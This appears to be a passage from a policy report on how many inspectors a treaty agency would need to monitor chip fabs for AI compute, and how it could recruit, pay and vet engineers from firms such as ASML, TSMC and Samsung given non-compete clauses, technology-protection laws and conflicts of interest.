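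To decide how often to visit, the IAEA starts from the time a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. Zahradnik explains that it aims to detect the diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of irradiated material within three, and of less dangerous material within twelve. Monthly visits to fabs would match the strictest of these goals. Since a wafer spends months in production, monthly visits would also give inspectors more than one chance to see it before it left the fab, while inspectors who came quarterly might miss it altogether.

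Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei write in *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* that IAEA teams usually have two to ten members, so a team of four is towards the small end. The IAEA says a visit to a nuclear power plant takes four to ten hours, while a visit to a fuel fabrication plant may take about a week. A semiconductor fab is more like the fuel plant, because its material keeps changing form as it moves through the building.

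A team of four has 20 inspector-days in a five-day visit. It might spend three on the scanners, two on the building, seven on the logs, five on the wafer accounts and three on samples. This rough allocation suggests that each team needs at least one specialist. With only one, that person could easily spend all five days on the logs. The team would have no equipment engineer unless one of the other three members was qualified, and the factory-data analyst would have to work remotely.

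The assumption of 100 field days is the most doubtful. It comes from the IAEA's 2024 job notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*, which mentions around 100 days of duty travel a year. Duty travel presumably includes journeys, meetings and training as well as inspections. Inspectors spent only 52 days each in the field in 2021, based on figures from Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei. With 52 field days, the same workload requires 139 inspectors, including 35 specialists.

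The IAEA's 2008 inspections support the lower figure of 52 inspection days per inspector per year. The IAEA reports that 2,118 inspections in 2015 took 13,248 days, or about 6.3 days each. At that rate, the 2,036 inspections in 2008 would have taken about 12,700 days. That would require 127 inspectors working 100 days each, about half the 246 the agency had, or 245 inspectors working 52 days each. The data are less precise than this close match suggests, since some support staff also inspected, but the comparison is a good reason to treat the estimate of 72 as too low for the assumed workload.

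The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds up to whole people.

| Assumption changed | Inspectors | Specialists, at one per team |
|---|---|---|
| None (illustrative case) | 72 | 18 |
| 10 sites | 24 | 6 |
| 80 sites | 192 | 48 |
| Quarterly visits | 24 | 6 |
| Teams of two | 36 | 18 |
| Teams of ten | 180 | 18 |
| Ten-day visits | 144 | 36 |
| 52 field days per inspector | 139 | 35 |

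Several inputs could be wrong at once. With 80 sites and 52 field days per inspector, the agency would need about 370 inspectors, more than the IAEA's core group. With 10 sites, quarterly visits and 100 field days per inspector, it would need eight. The formula is useful mainly for seeing which decisions matter, including the number of sites, which negotiators would set.

The 360 visits a year in the illustrative case are fewer than a fifth of the IAEA's inspections in 2008, but they would be much longer. IAEA figures for 2023 show that its verifications took about 4.6 field days each, compared with 20 for a fab visit. If a fab visit also took 4.6 field days, the agency would need only about 32 inspectors, even if each worked just 52 field days a year. But such short visits seem optimistic for a plant with thousands of wafers in process, at least until inspectors know it well.

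An annual full stock-take at each fab would add to the total. The IAEA sometimes needs up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days to check everything at a large facility. Checks of that size at 30 fabs would take 2,100 to 4,200 inspector-days a year, or another 21 to 42 inspectors working 100 field days each.

Negotiators might prefer to keep inspectors on site all the time. Keeping two people on duty at each of 30 fabs for one shift a day, every day of the year, would take about 100 inspectors, assuming they lived nearby and worked 220 days a year. Fabs run day and night, so covering three shifts would take about 300. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspection could be continuous at 30 fabs if governments paid for 300 inspectors, but instruments would be cheaper.

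The IAEA already relies heavily on monitoring equipment. In 2023 it had 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and received data remotely from 165 of them. If similar equipment let a chip agency visit fabs every two months instead of every month, the illustrative corps would shrink to 36 inspectors. The agency would need technicians to maintain the equipment, but they could be generalists.

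### How many recruits?

If a chip agency strictly applied the IAEA's seven-year limit on tenure and every inspector stayed for the full term, it would have to replace about 10 inspectors a year with a staff of 72, or about 20 with a staff of 139. The IAEA has reported hiring 15 to 25 inspectors a year from around 250 applications, so either number looks achievable for an established organisation.

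In practice the agency would need somewhat more. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a later job notice, requires recruits to complete six months of training before they take up their duties. If each person then worked for six and a half years, a corps of 72 would need 11 recruits a year. If people stayed for an average of four years, including training, it would need about 21. The agency would also want spare inspectors in case governments rejected some.

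Building the corps would be harder than maintaining it. At 20 recruits a year, the agency would take nearly four years to reach 72 inspectors and about seven to reach 139, by which time the first group would be leaving. Hiring everyone at once would avoid the delay, but all the inspectors would then reach the tenure cap in the same year. The agency could prevent this by giving its first recruits contracts of different lengths.

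The specialists are a small part of these totals. Replacing 18 of them over seven years means hiring two or three a year, and replacing 35 means hiring five. Even if the agency wanted three specialists on every team, it would need about a hundred people, while the large chipmakers and toolmakers together employ tens of thousands of engineers.

The main limit on recruitment may be eligibility and is unlikely to be the total supply of engineers. Suppose that 10,000 engineers know advanced chip production well enough and that one in 50 would take the job, which leaves 200 candidates. If conflict-of-interest rules excluded three-quarters of them and governments objected to half of the rest, 25 would remain. These proportions are guesses, but 25 candidates would be enough to fill 18 specialist posts and not 35. If the conflict rules excluded only half the candidates, the final pool would double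 to 50, the same gain as finding another 10,000 qualified engineers.

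## Where the engineers work, what they earn and what stops them moving

The earlier guess that 10,000 engineers know advanced chip production well enough to inspect it was probably too low. ASML employs about that many people to look after its machines in customers' fabs, and the big chipmakers employ thousands more to run them. But nobody seems to publish a count of lithography engineers, so any estimate has to start from company headcounts, which mostly cover people in other jobs.

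### Toolmakers

ASML had 44,209 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, with 21,072 in operations, 16,448 in research and development, and 6,689 in sales and support. It does not list field service engineers separately. ASML's careers page, *Customer Support*, gives a figure of over 10,000 "Customer Support Engineers" for more than 5,000 machines. Its page for customers, *Customer support*, gives around 10,000 support employees, including applications specialists, who help fabs get better results from the machines. The customer page's description is probably more accurate. If the 10,000 also includes the 1,000 or more support staff at headquarters, about 9,000 people work in or near fabs. That is more than the total for sales and support, so ASML presumably counts many of them under operations.

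The company reports its staff by country and each country's share of its research staff. Subtracting the research staff from each country's total gives an upper limit on the number of field engineers there, since the remainder also includes factory, sales and office workers.

| Country | ASML staff, 2025 | Outside research and development (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 23,546 | 12,000 |
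| United States | 8,317 | 4,900 |
| Taiwan | 4,576 | 4,100 |
| South Korea | 2,678 | 2,500 |
| China | 2,043 | 1,600 |
| Elsewhere | 3,049 | 2,700 |

In Taiwan and South Korea, most of the people in the last column probably support customers. In the United States, many work in ASML's own factories. About 700 of its American staff are in Arizona, and ASML (2025) says hundreds of them are engineers who work inside the region's fabs. The Chinese staff have serviced only DUV machines in China, because ASML has never had a licence to ship an EUV scanner there. They would still be well suited to inspecting a DUV fab whose operator claimed to make only car chips.

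ASML's support department has separate career paths for frontline engineers, who work on whole machines in the fab, and technical experts, who know one part of the machine in depth and advise remotely. An agency would want frontline engineers on its teams, but might need only one or two technical experts at headquarters.

Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, also make DUV scanners. Nikon has roughly 20,000 employees and Canon roughly 170,000, but most of them work on cameras, printers and other products. Probably a few thousand at most could inspect a scanner.

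ASML could quickly replace 35 departing engineers, but not with equally experienced people. It expects its new training centre in Phoenix to teach more than 1,000 engineers a year, or about 40 every two weeks, and *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* gives an eventual target of 2,000 a year. The same article says that new engineers need three to six months to learn simple maintenance and longer to learn complex repairs. The agency would want people well past that stage, so ASML would notice losing them.

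In January 2026 ASML announced a net cut of about 1,700 positions, although Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that it still expected customer support to grow. Most of the cuts were in management and in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *ASML booked record sales of €32.7 billion in 2025* (2026). Some of those managers will have begun as engineers. An inspectorate that already existed could have approached them, and it would be worth setting aside a little money to hire people when companies make such cuts.

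### Chipmakers

TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024. It classed 40,477 of them as professionals, 24,404 as technicians, 10,207 as assistant engineers or clerical staff, and the rest as managers. The professionals include process engineers and presumably also researchers, accountants and lawyers.

If half of TSMC's professionals run production processes or maintain equipment, and one in eight of those works on lithography, the company would have about 2,500 lithography engineers. Both fractions are guesses. The second is based only on lithography being one of perhaps eight main groups of production steps.

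The financial data site Stock Analysis, on its page *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, lists 85,100 employees at Intel and 53,000 at Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Samsung's chip division has roughly 75,000, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix about 34,000, and China's SMIC around 20,000. If lithography engineers make up the same share of these workforces as in the estimate for TSMC, the five companies together employ about 8,000 of them. Japan would add some more, mainly at the memory maker Kioxia.

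Together with ASML's field staff, that makes about 20,000 people who work with scanners. The true number could easily be half or double that, and many of these engineers know only older machines. But the estimate leaves out specialists in etching, memory stacking and packaging, whom the agency would also need.

The agency would need very few people by comparison. TSMC's professional staff grew by 3,670 in 2024, or about ten a day, so 18 process specialists would equal less than two days of that growth.

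### Research centres, officials and retirees

Imec, the Belgian research institute, has around 6,000 people, including visiting researchers from industry. It is the most obvious place outside a company to find someone who understands the newest lithography, but it has close ties to chip companies and their suppliers. ASML signed a five-year partnership with imec in March 2025, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and TSMC counts the institute among its long-standing research partners.

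Universities have the same difficulty. ASML lists partnerships with the technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, and with Stanford, MIT and several other American universities. A professor of optics could help design inspection methods or check a colleague's analysis of scanner data, but few academics have run a process that has to work thousands of times a day.

Export-control officials are easier for governments to lend, but there are few of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has several hundred employees to cover every kind of controlled product, and only about a dozen of its export control officers work abroad. These officers visit foreign companies to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be, which is good experience for a generalist inspector.

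Retirees look like the best source of people with both knowledge and free time, but there are fewer than one might expect. ASML's workforce grew from 16,500 in 2016 to more than 44,000 in 2025, so at least three-fifths of its current staff joined during those years. TSMC's employees were only 36 years old on average in 2024. ASML shipped its first EUV scanner for high-volume production in 2018, so an engineer who retired before then may know DUV scanners very well but has never seen an EUV machine in ordinary production.

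Retired engineers' knowledge of old machines is still valuable, including to ASML. Nearly all the scanners in its PAS 5500 series, introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use. ASML has been redesigning parts and recovering lost documentation to keep them running until at least 2035, and mentions experienced engineers retiring as one of the problems. These machines are too old to make AI processors, but something similar will presumably happen with the DUV scanners that can.

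An agency would also have to compete for retired engineers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project to build an EUV machine had hired recently retired ASML engineers of Chinese origin. China's recruiters offered semiconductor specialists abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), more than any inspectorate will pay.

### How bad is the skills shortage?

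In the joint statement from its June meeting, the World Semiconductor Council (2026) calls the lack of skilled workers one of the most severe risks to the sector and expects the industry to need more than one million additional skilled workers by 2030. The council brings together industry associations from China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

The consultancy Deloitte published the figure of one million in 2022, before the boom in AI chips. It covers the whole industry, including chip designers, and the council thinks the gaps in design may matter more than those in fabs. The council also has an interest in describing the shortage as severe, because it wants governments to speed up visas and pay for training. These points don't disprove the shortage, but an agency can learn almost nothing from the figure about how hard it would be to hire 35 specialists.

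Companies seem worried about a longer-term shortage of workers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that he feared Taiwan's low birth rate would leave too few engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reported. ASML mentions "global talent shortages" among the forces affecting its plans.

The shortage would affect an inspectorate mainly when engineers tried to leave their employers. A manager who can't easily replace a good lithography engineer will make a counter-offer, and will be reluctant to lend the engineer to an agency for two years. The council also urges governments and companies to rehire experienced older workers or let them stay longer. If that happens, fewer people will be free to become inspectors at 60.

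The council could still be useful. Its June meeting included delegation heads from TSMC, Samsung, Kioxia and a Chinese company, and few other bodies regularly bring that group together. An agency that wanted to reach retired engineers in all six places could start with the council's member associations.

### What the IAEA pays

In its 2024 notice for P-3 grade inspectors, the IAEA offered a base salary of $64,121 and a post adjustment of $38,344, or $102,465 in all. The post adjustment reflects the cost of living where the person works. Two IAEA P-3 notices from 2026, *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* and *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)*, start at a base of $71,335, with post adjustments of $35,382 and $37,166, for totals of about $106,700 and $108,500.

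Base salary has risen by 11 percent since 2024, but total pay has risen by only 4 to 6 percent. The UN occasionally moves part of the post adjustment into the base, which raises the advertised salary without raising total pay. Total pay is therefore the better figure for comparing offers.

| Grade | Base, 2026 | Post adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-2 | $56,046 | $30,377 | $86,423 |
| P-3 | $71,335 | $35,382 to $37,166 | $106,717 to $108,501 |
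| P-4 | $86,027 | $48,433 | $134,460 |
| P-5 | $103,165 | $53,749 | $156,914 |

The figures for the other grades come from the IAEA's *Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations)(P2)*, *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)* and *Senior Inspector(P5)*. All are starting salaries, and the post adjustments may be for different months or places.

The salaries are tax-free. The United States taxes its citizens' earnings from the IAEA, but the agency refunds the tax. Staff must pay pension contributions and health insurance, which probably take around a tenth of their salary. They may also get help with rent and school fees, extra money for dependants, and six weeks' holiday.

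### What a fab engineer would give up

The best-known comparison of inspectors' pay with industry pay is in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 article from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They say that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Before tax, the lowest figure for engineers is almost four times the highest figure for inspectors. They conclude that an AI inspectorate would be trying to recruit people whom industry would pay much more.

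A single fab engineer earning TSMC's average pay in Taiwan would take home almost the same amount as the IAEA's starting pay at P-3. TSMC's pay and benefits, including bonuses and profit sharing, averaged about $136,000 per employee worldwide, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. After income tax and the main social contributions, that would leave roughly $110,000.

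TaiwanPlus also says that average pay for engineering roles in Taiwan exceeded $60,000, which is hard to reconcile with an average of $136,000 for everyone. Bonuses probably explain the difference. TSMC set aside NT$206 billion for staff bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, or about $74,000 each if spread evenly over 90,000 people at an assumed 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. The $60,000 may exclude bonuses, or it may be only a lower bound.

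To take home the $107,000 that a new P-3 inspector receives, an engineer would need a pre-tax salary that varies a lot by country. The estimates below are for a single person with no children and use tax rules from 2024 or 2025. They assume 31 Taiwan dollars or 1,400 won to the US dollar, and $1.16 to the euro.

| Country | Pay before tax that leaves about $107,000 | Evidence on actual pay |
|---|---|---|
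| Taiwan | $130,000 | $136,000, TSMC's worldwide average |
| United States (Arizona) | $145,000 | $119,000, median for electrical and electronics engineers in 2024 |
| South Korea | $157,000 | $93,000, average at Samsung Electronics in 2024 |
| Netherlands | $189,000 | Probably much less for most ASML engineers |

The comparison is crude, because the American figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median across all industries and the Samsung average includes people who make phones and televisions. Still, it suggests that an ordinary engineer in the Netherlands, Arizona or South Korea might be better off at the IAEA. Dutch engineers would gain most, because high earners in the Netherlands pay almost 50 percent tax on the top part of their income.

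The agency would need unusually skilled engineers, such as a lithography engineer who could recognise a false rework record. Suppose that engineer earns $250,000 at TSMC. After tax and contributions that would be about $180,000, which is $73,000 more than a P-3 inspector gets and $23,000 more than a P-5. The gap matters, but it is much smaller than the one facing a machine-learning engineer.

Profit sharing is also growing. Wei said in June that TSMC's had risen by roughly 30 percent a year since 2023 and would rise by more than that in 2026. SK Hynix agreed with its unions in September 2025 to give staff 10 percent of its operating profit. On 2025 profits of about 47 trillion won, that is about 140 million won, or $100,000, for each of its 34,000 employees. Many SK Hynix engineers probably now earn more than the break-even figure in the table. If AI chip sales fell, these bonuses would fall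 too, and the agency would find it much easier to hire.

The timing of bonuses could matter almost as much as their size. TSMC paid half of its 2025 bonuses in quarterly instalments and scheduled the other half for July 2026. If it pays that half only to people still employed in July, an average employee who left for a training course in March, as an IAEA recruit might, would lose about $37,000. A chip agency could start its course in August instead, or compensate recruits for the loss. SK Hynix holds back a fifth of each year's profit share and pays it over the following two years, so changing the start date would not avoid the loss for its employees.

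Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away skilled people. An engineer who returns to a fab after seven years of inspecting may be out of date and have missed two promotions. Comparisons of annual salaries don't include this loss, which for someone aged 35 could be larger than any figure in the table.

Families may also object to moving. The IAEA can station inspectors at its regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto as well as in Vienna. A chip agency might hire more people if it had an office within commuting distance of the main fabs, although it would have to stop inspectors from inspecting plants run by their friends.

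### Raising the offer

The International Civil Service Commission, a UN body, determines IAEA salaries, according to the agency's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*. The commission recommends a base scale, which the UN General Assembly must approve. By long tradition, the UN tries to pay enough to attract people from the best-paid national civil service, and it uses the US federal government as the standard. Professional staff are meant to take home 10 to 20 percent more than comparable American officials.

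UN pay therefore rises with US federal pay, regardless of what TSMC offers. The IAEA couldn't decide on its own to pay inspectors more because chip engineers were in high demand, and neither could a new agency that joined the same pay system.

The easiest way to pay more within the system is to hire at a higher grade. Someone with ten years in a fab could reasonably start at P-4, which pays about $27,000 a year more than P-3. Since 2016 the UN's rules have also allowed a recruitment incentive for experts in highly specialised fields, when an organisation can't otherwise attract them. The incentive can be up to 25 percent of base salary for each year of the contract. A P-4 specialist with the full incentive would get about $156,000, tax-free. That matches the take-home pay of someone earning around $210,000 in Taiwan.

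Britain's AI Security Institute has taken the idea of an allowance further. The institute tests advanced AI models for the government and has to compete with AI companies for researchers. The highest technical package in its 2025 job notices was £145,000, made up of a £68,770 civil service salary and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent. The government could pay this allowance without changing the salary scale for everyone else.

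Pay of £145,000 comes to about £89,000 after British tax, or $118,000 at $1.33 to the pound. A P-4 officer at the IAEA already takes home more than that. So matching the institute's pay wouldn't help a chip agency much, but using its method might, particularly if the allowance could be adjusted to market pay each year.

A new treaty could also set salaries outside the UN scale. The European Patent Office, which employs several thousand engineers and scientists to examine patents, sets its own salaries, and they are exempt from national income tax. Governments would probably resist a generous separate scale for a whole inspectorate but might accept one for a few dozen people. Paying 35 process specialists an extra $50,000 each would cost $1.75 million a year, about the price of 56 Nvidia H100 processors.

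Paying engineers more would be awkward within inspection teams. A generalist with ten years of inspection experience might earn $50,000 less than the new lithography engineer she supervised. Such differences are common in industry, but international organisations tend to be proud of paying the same for the same grade. Having the engineers' former companies top up their salaries would avoid the cost but undermine the engineers' independence, which would be a much worse problem.

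### Non-compete clauses

Many chip engineers have signed a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. The rules on these clauses differ considerably depending on where the engineers work.

California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, but most other American states with large fabs enforce reasonable ones. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them in 2024. A federal court in Texas blocked the ban, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. In Taiwan a clause can last for two years at most, and the employer must pay the engineer at least half of their former monthly wage throughout. China also has a two-year limit and requires monthly compensation, and it allows the clauses only for managers, senior technical staff and others who know the company's secrets. South Korean and Dutch judges decide case by case whether a restriction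 goes too far.

Courts can enforce these clauses. A researcher on high-bandwidth memory left SK Hynix in 2022 after promising not to join a competitor for two years, then went to Micron. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there until the two years were up, and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day he disobeyed.

Engineers and executives can still face legal action over a new job after they retire. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president who had retired that summer and then joined Intel. TSMC based its case on his non-compete agreement and on trade-secrets law. Intel denied that he had brought any secrets with him.

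An inspectorate is better placed than Micron or Intel to hire engineers bound by non-compete clauses, because it doesn't make or sell chips and so shouldn't count as a competitor. Some clauses are worded more broadly, though, and an engineer who has to hire a lawyer to check may decide to stay in their current job. Governments could settle the matter by agreeing in the treaty that no non-compete clause applies to work for the inspectorate. The clauses would then matter mainly when inspectors wanted to return to industry.

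### Laws that protect technology

Criminal law is a more serious obstacle, particularly in South Korea and Taiwan. It generally allows engineers to change jobs but punishes them for taking protected knowledge with them, and they can't unlearn that knowledge when they leave.

South Korea's law on industrial technology gives special protection to "national core technologies", which include several kinds of chip design and production. Anyone who leaks one for use abroad faces at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won, or over $4 million. A separate 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies name key specialists, with the government's approval, and sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors. A company that suspects a leak can also ask the government when such a specialist has entered or left the country.

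Taiwan tightened its National Security Act in 2022. Stealing a "national core key technology" for a foreign power can bring 5 to 12 years in prison, and the official list includes production processes at 14 nanometres and below. In August 2025 prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer under the act, along with two engineers who had still been working there. The former engineer had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that supplies TSMC, and prosecutors said he had sought information about TSMC's newest process to help his new employer win business. The case will have made other engineers careful about whom they talk to, even at suppliers from friendly countries.

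A former Samsung engineer inspecting a fab in China might recognise a false record because Samsung does the same step differently. If she explained her reasoning to a Chinese colleague, or wrote it in a report that the plant's owner could read, she might be disclosing a core technology abroad. She might never be prosecuted, but she would be taking the risk personally. The treaty would have to give inspectors legal protection for what they say at work, and each member would have to write that protection into its own law before the agency began to recruit.

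Taiwan also requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before travelling to mainland China, and this requirement can last for up to three years after the funded work ends. It is probably a bigger obstacle for academics and staff of public research institutes than for most TSMC engineers. An agency that hired Taiwanese researchers because they seemed more independent than company engineers might therefore be unable to send them to the plants it needs to inspect in mainland China.

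### Getting out of China

China controls departures more directly. Its state secrets law requires people whose jobs involve secret information to get approval to travel abroad. After leaving those jobs, they can't freely emigrate or take a new post for a further period. Chinese companies don't publish how many of their chip engineers hold such jobs. Engineers on state-backed lithography projects very likely do, and they would know most about what a Chinese fab could achieve without EUV scanners.

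Informal pressure may affect many more engineers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The report concerned AI companies, and SMIC's process engineers may not all have had the same instruction. Still, a Chinese engineer who applied to an international inspectorate without asking first would be putting their career at considerable risk. The agency would probably get only the Chinese specialists whom Beijing chose to release.

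## Conflicts of interest and trade secrets

Suppose the agency hires an engineer who worked on lithography at Samsung for 12 years, then sends her to inspect a TSMC fab. The two companies compete to make processors for the same customers. TSMC's managers would have several reasons to object to her, and a rule that addressed one might not address the others.

### A Samsung engineer at a TSMC fab

An inspector who used to work for Samsung and still owns its shares gains when TSMC loses orders. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, production of AI chips stops wherever monitoring is not in place, so a bad report from her on TSMC could send some of its customers to Samsung. If she held $200,000 in Samsung shares, a 5 percent rise would earn her $10,000. Pensions are less of a worry because they depend little on how the old employer fares. Taiwan's compulsory workplace pension goes into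 an account in the worker's own name, and ASML's Dutch staff belong to an industry-wide fund.

The hope of another job could influence a former Samsung employee inspecting TSMC, even if neither company offers her anything. She has a reason to be hard on TSMC if she wants to return to Samsung, and a reason to be easy on it if she wants to work for TSMC.

She would also learn things at TSMC that Samsung would like to know. She would see what share of TSMC's chips work when she checked the wafer accounts, and the order of the production steps when she looked for false rework records. She might use this knowledge at Samsung years later without meaning to, when a colleague suggested something she had seen fail at TSMC.

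An inspector's dependence on toolmakers is less obvious. To find out whether someone had altered a scanner's log, she would probably have to ask ASML, which made the scanner and has little to gain from helping an agency find fault with a large customer. Other toolmakers are in the same position. Tokyo Electron, for example, supplies TSMC, Samsung and Intel (Fortune, 2025). If she hoped to work for a toolmaker later, she too would have a reason not to upset its customers.

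A South Korean inspector's government might also want to know what she had seen. Officials could ask her on a visit home, and she might feel obliged to answer. A Chinese colleague from SMIC would be in a harder position, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Links between UN inspectors and intelligence services damaged the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, and having inspectors sell their shares does not prevent such links.

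### What departing engineers have taken

None of the recent court cases involved an inspector, but they show why chipmakers would worry about one.

In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison for using his relationships with former colleagues to photograph and copy TSMC's secrets (Chan, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, 2026). The judge thought he mainly wanted to do better at his job. Three engineers who worked at TSMC at the time received two to six years. The Supreme Court rejected two appeals in July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026), including Chen's (IO+, *Industrial espionage*, 2026).

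TSMC said during the investigation that Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was not a competitor and that the secrets had gone no further, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026), but Chen still went to prison. The fact that an inspectorate wouldn't be a competitor either is therefore unlikely to reassure TSMC.

A South Korean case shows that an engineer can take important trade secrets out of a company in a few pages of notes. A Samsung researcher called Jeon copied the main document for making a type of memory chip, which covers about 600 production steps, onto 12 pages of a notebook, then joined CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*, Jeon is appealing against a seven-year sentence, while a former Samsung department head who recruited engineers for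 CXMT has a final sentence of six years and four months. Prosecutors also say that a supplier that employed former SK Hynix staff passed SK Hynix's technology to CXMT in return for equipment orders.

A document like Jeon's gives the order of the steps, the temperatures and pressures, and the types of machine. It does not guarantee a working process, as Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* points out, but it saves a great deal of trial and error. A lithography engineer inspecting a car-chip fab for hidden AI processors would also ask to see the order of the steps, so the inspector would need some of the same information as a thief.

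Prosecutors in the CXMT case say that the company first tried and failed to make chips using what the Samsung engineers it had hired remembered, and then obtained the document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. If they are right, an inspector who leaves with only what she remembers is much less dangerous than one with a camera. But this is a prosecution claim about one process, and some secrets are short enough to remember. Anyone could remember that 62 percent of the chips on a new production line work, for example, and a rival or a large customer would want to know that.

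A former SK Hynix employee photographed 170 confidential documents, about 5,900 pages, and copied parts of them into a résumé for Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence (Yeo, 2026, *Ex-SK hynix employee gets prison term upheld*). An inspector near the end of her contract would face the same temptation to show a future employer how much she knew.

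In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years for sending files from ASML and another technology company to a person in Russia. The judges acquitted him of receiving payment (Euronews, *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML*, 2025), so an agency that checked only his bank account would have missed him.

Searching people for cameras, memory sticks and notebooks as they leave the fab would make most of these thefts harder. The agency could agree to such searches without losing many recruits, since fab engineers are used to them.

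Governments have a similar fear about their own secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state has to be open to show that it is complying with an agreement but believes that openness makes it less secure. The paper calls this the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. In a fab, the company and its government would both have something to lose, and they might not agree on what to hide.

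### Rules an agency could borrow

The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the agency to take every precaution to protect such secrets. Neither text covers where an inspector may work afterwards. This omission matters less in the nuclear industry, where many inspectors come from public bodies and can return to them without joining a competitor of the plants they inspected.

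The IAEA had 280 consultants in June 2025, who work as individuals and do not represent an institution. It recently revised their contracts to strengthen the terms on conflicts of interest, including possible commercial advantage, and it tells hiring managers to look for conflicts when they choose consultants. A chip agency would need similar terms for retired engineers, because one who advises the agency for a month might advise a chipmaker the month after.

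The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, offers a closer model, since it inspects private chemical plants that compete with each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The organisation grades sensitive information at three levels and restricts who may see it. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak it and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A special commission settles disputes between the organisation and a member state over a leak.

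Five years is about two generations of chip technology, so a similar agreement would probably cover most recipes for as long as they were worth stealing. TSMC might object to another provision of the annex, under which the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. The company would have to try to recover its losses from the inspector, who earns $107,000 a year and probably could not cover them.

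The US Commerce Department recently hired from the private sector to staff its CHIPS Program Office, which had $39 billion in subsidies to give chipmakers. I-Connect007's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces CHIPS for America Leaders and Staff* describes leaders with experience in government, industry and research.

Rep. Jayapal and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the office's use of Wall Street financiers and asked the department about possible abuses of the "revolving door" between government and finance (Rep. Jayapal's office, 2024). Their letter, published by Sen. Warren's office, warned that staff could give an undue advantage to their former employers and to companies that might employ them later, but they had not shown that anyone had done this.

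The office's staff were federal employees, so the general ethics laws applied to them. These laws make it a crime for officials to work on a matter that directly affects their own finances, unless they have an exemption or waiver. Officials must normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year, or two if the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 when they left. They can't accept a private supplement to their government salary. After they leave government, they may join a company whose application they handled, but they may never represent it to the government on that application. Officials who leak a company's trade secrets can be imprisoned for up to a year.

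The rules are looser for part-time advisers, whom the government calls special government employees. They may not work on matters that affect their own finances, but they are exempt from many other ethics rules, according to a Common Dreams article about a Pentagon investment office. One adviser there remained a managing partner at a venture capital firm. The CHIPS office also planned to use outside financial advisers. Its call for bids, in the US Department of Commerce's *Solicitations of Outside Advisors Information Collection Request*, included a section on conflicts of interest and disclosure.

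The one-year rule mainly protects the public, by stopping officials from favouring a former employer. It does much less to protect that employer's rivals, which is the bigger gap for a fab inspectorate. For example, a former Intel engineer who had sold her Intel shares could normally have assessed Samsung's application, including all its confidential plans, in her first week.

### What each remedy would cost in recruits

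The earlier estimate assumed that 200 qualified engineers would take the job. The percentages below are also guesses, but they help show which rules would shrink that pool the most.

Requiring recruits to disclose their interests and sell shares would deter few of them. Engineers would list their investments, recent employers, close relatives in the industry and any job offers, then sell their shares in chipmakers and toolmakers. Taiwan and South Korea don't tax ordinary investors' gains on listed shares, so a forced sale would cost most engineers there little. American engineers could owe a lot of tax, but the US government lets its own officials postpone the tax if they have to sell, and could do the same for inspectors. The agency would have to be careful about exempting index funds, because TSMC makes up more than a third of Taiwan's stock market. Perhaps 10 percent of the 200 would refuse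 to sell, which leaves 180.

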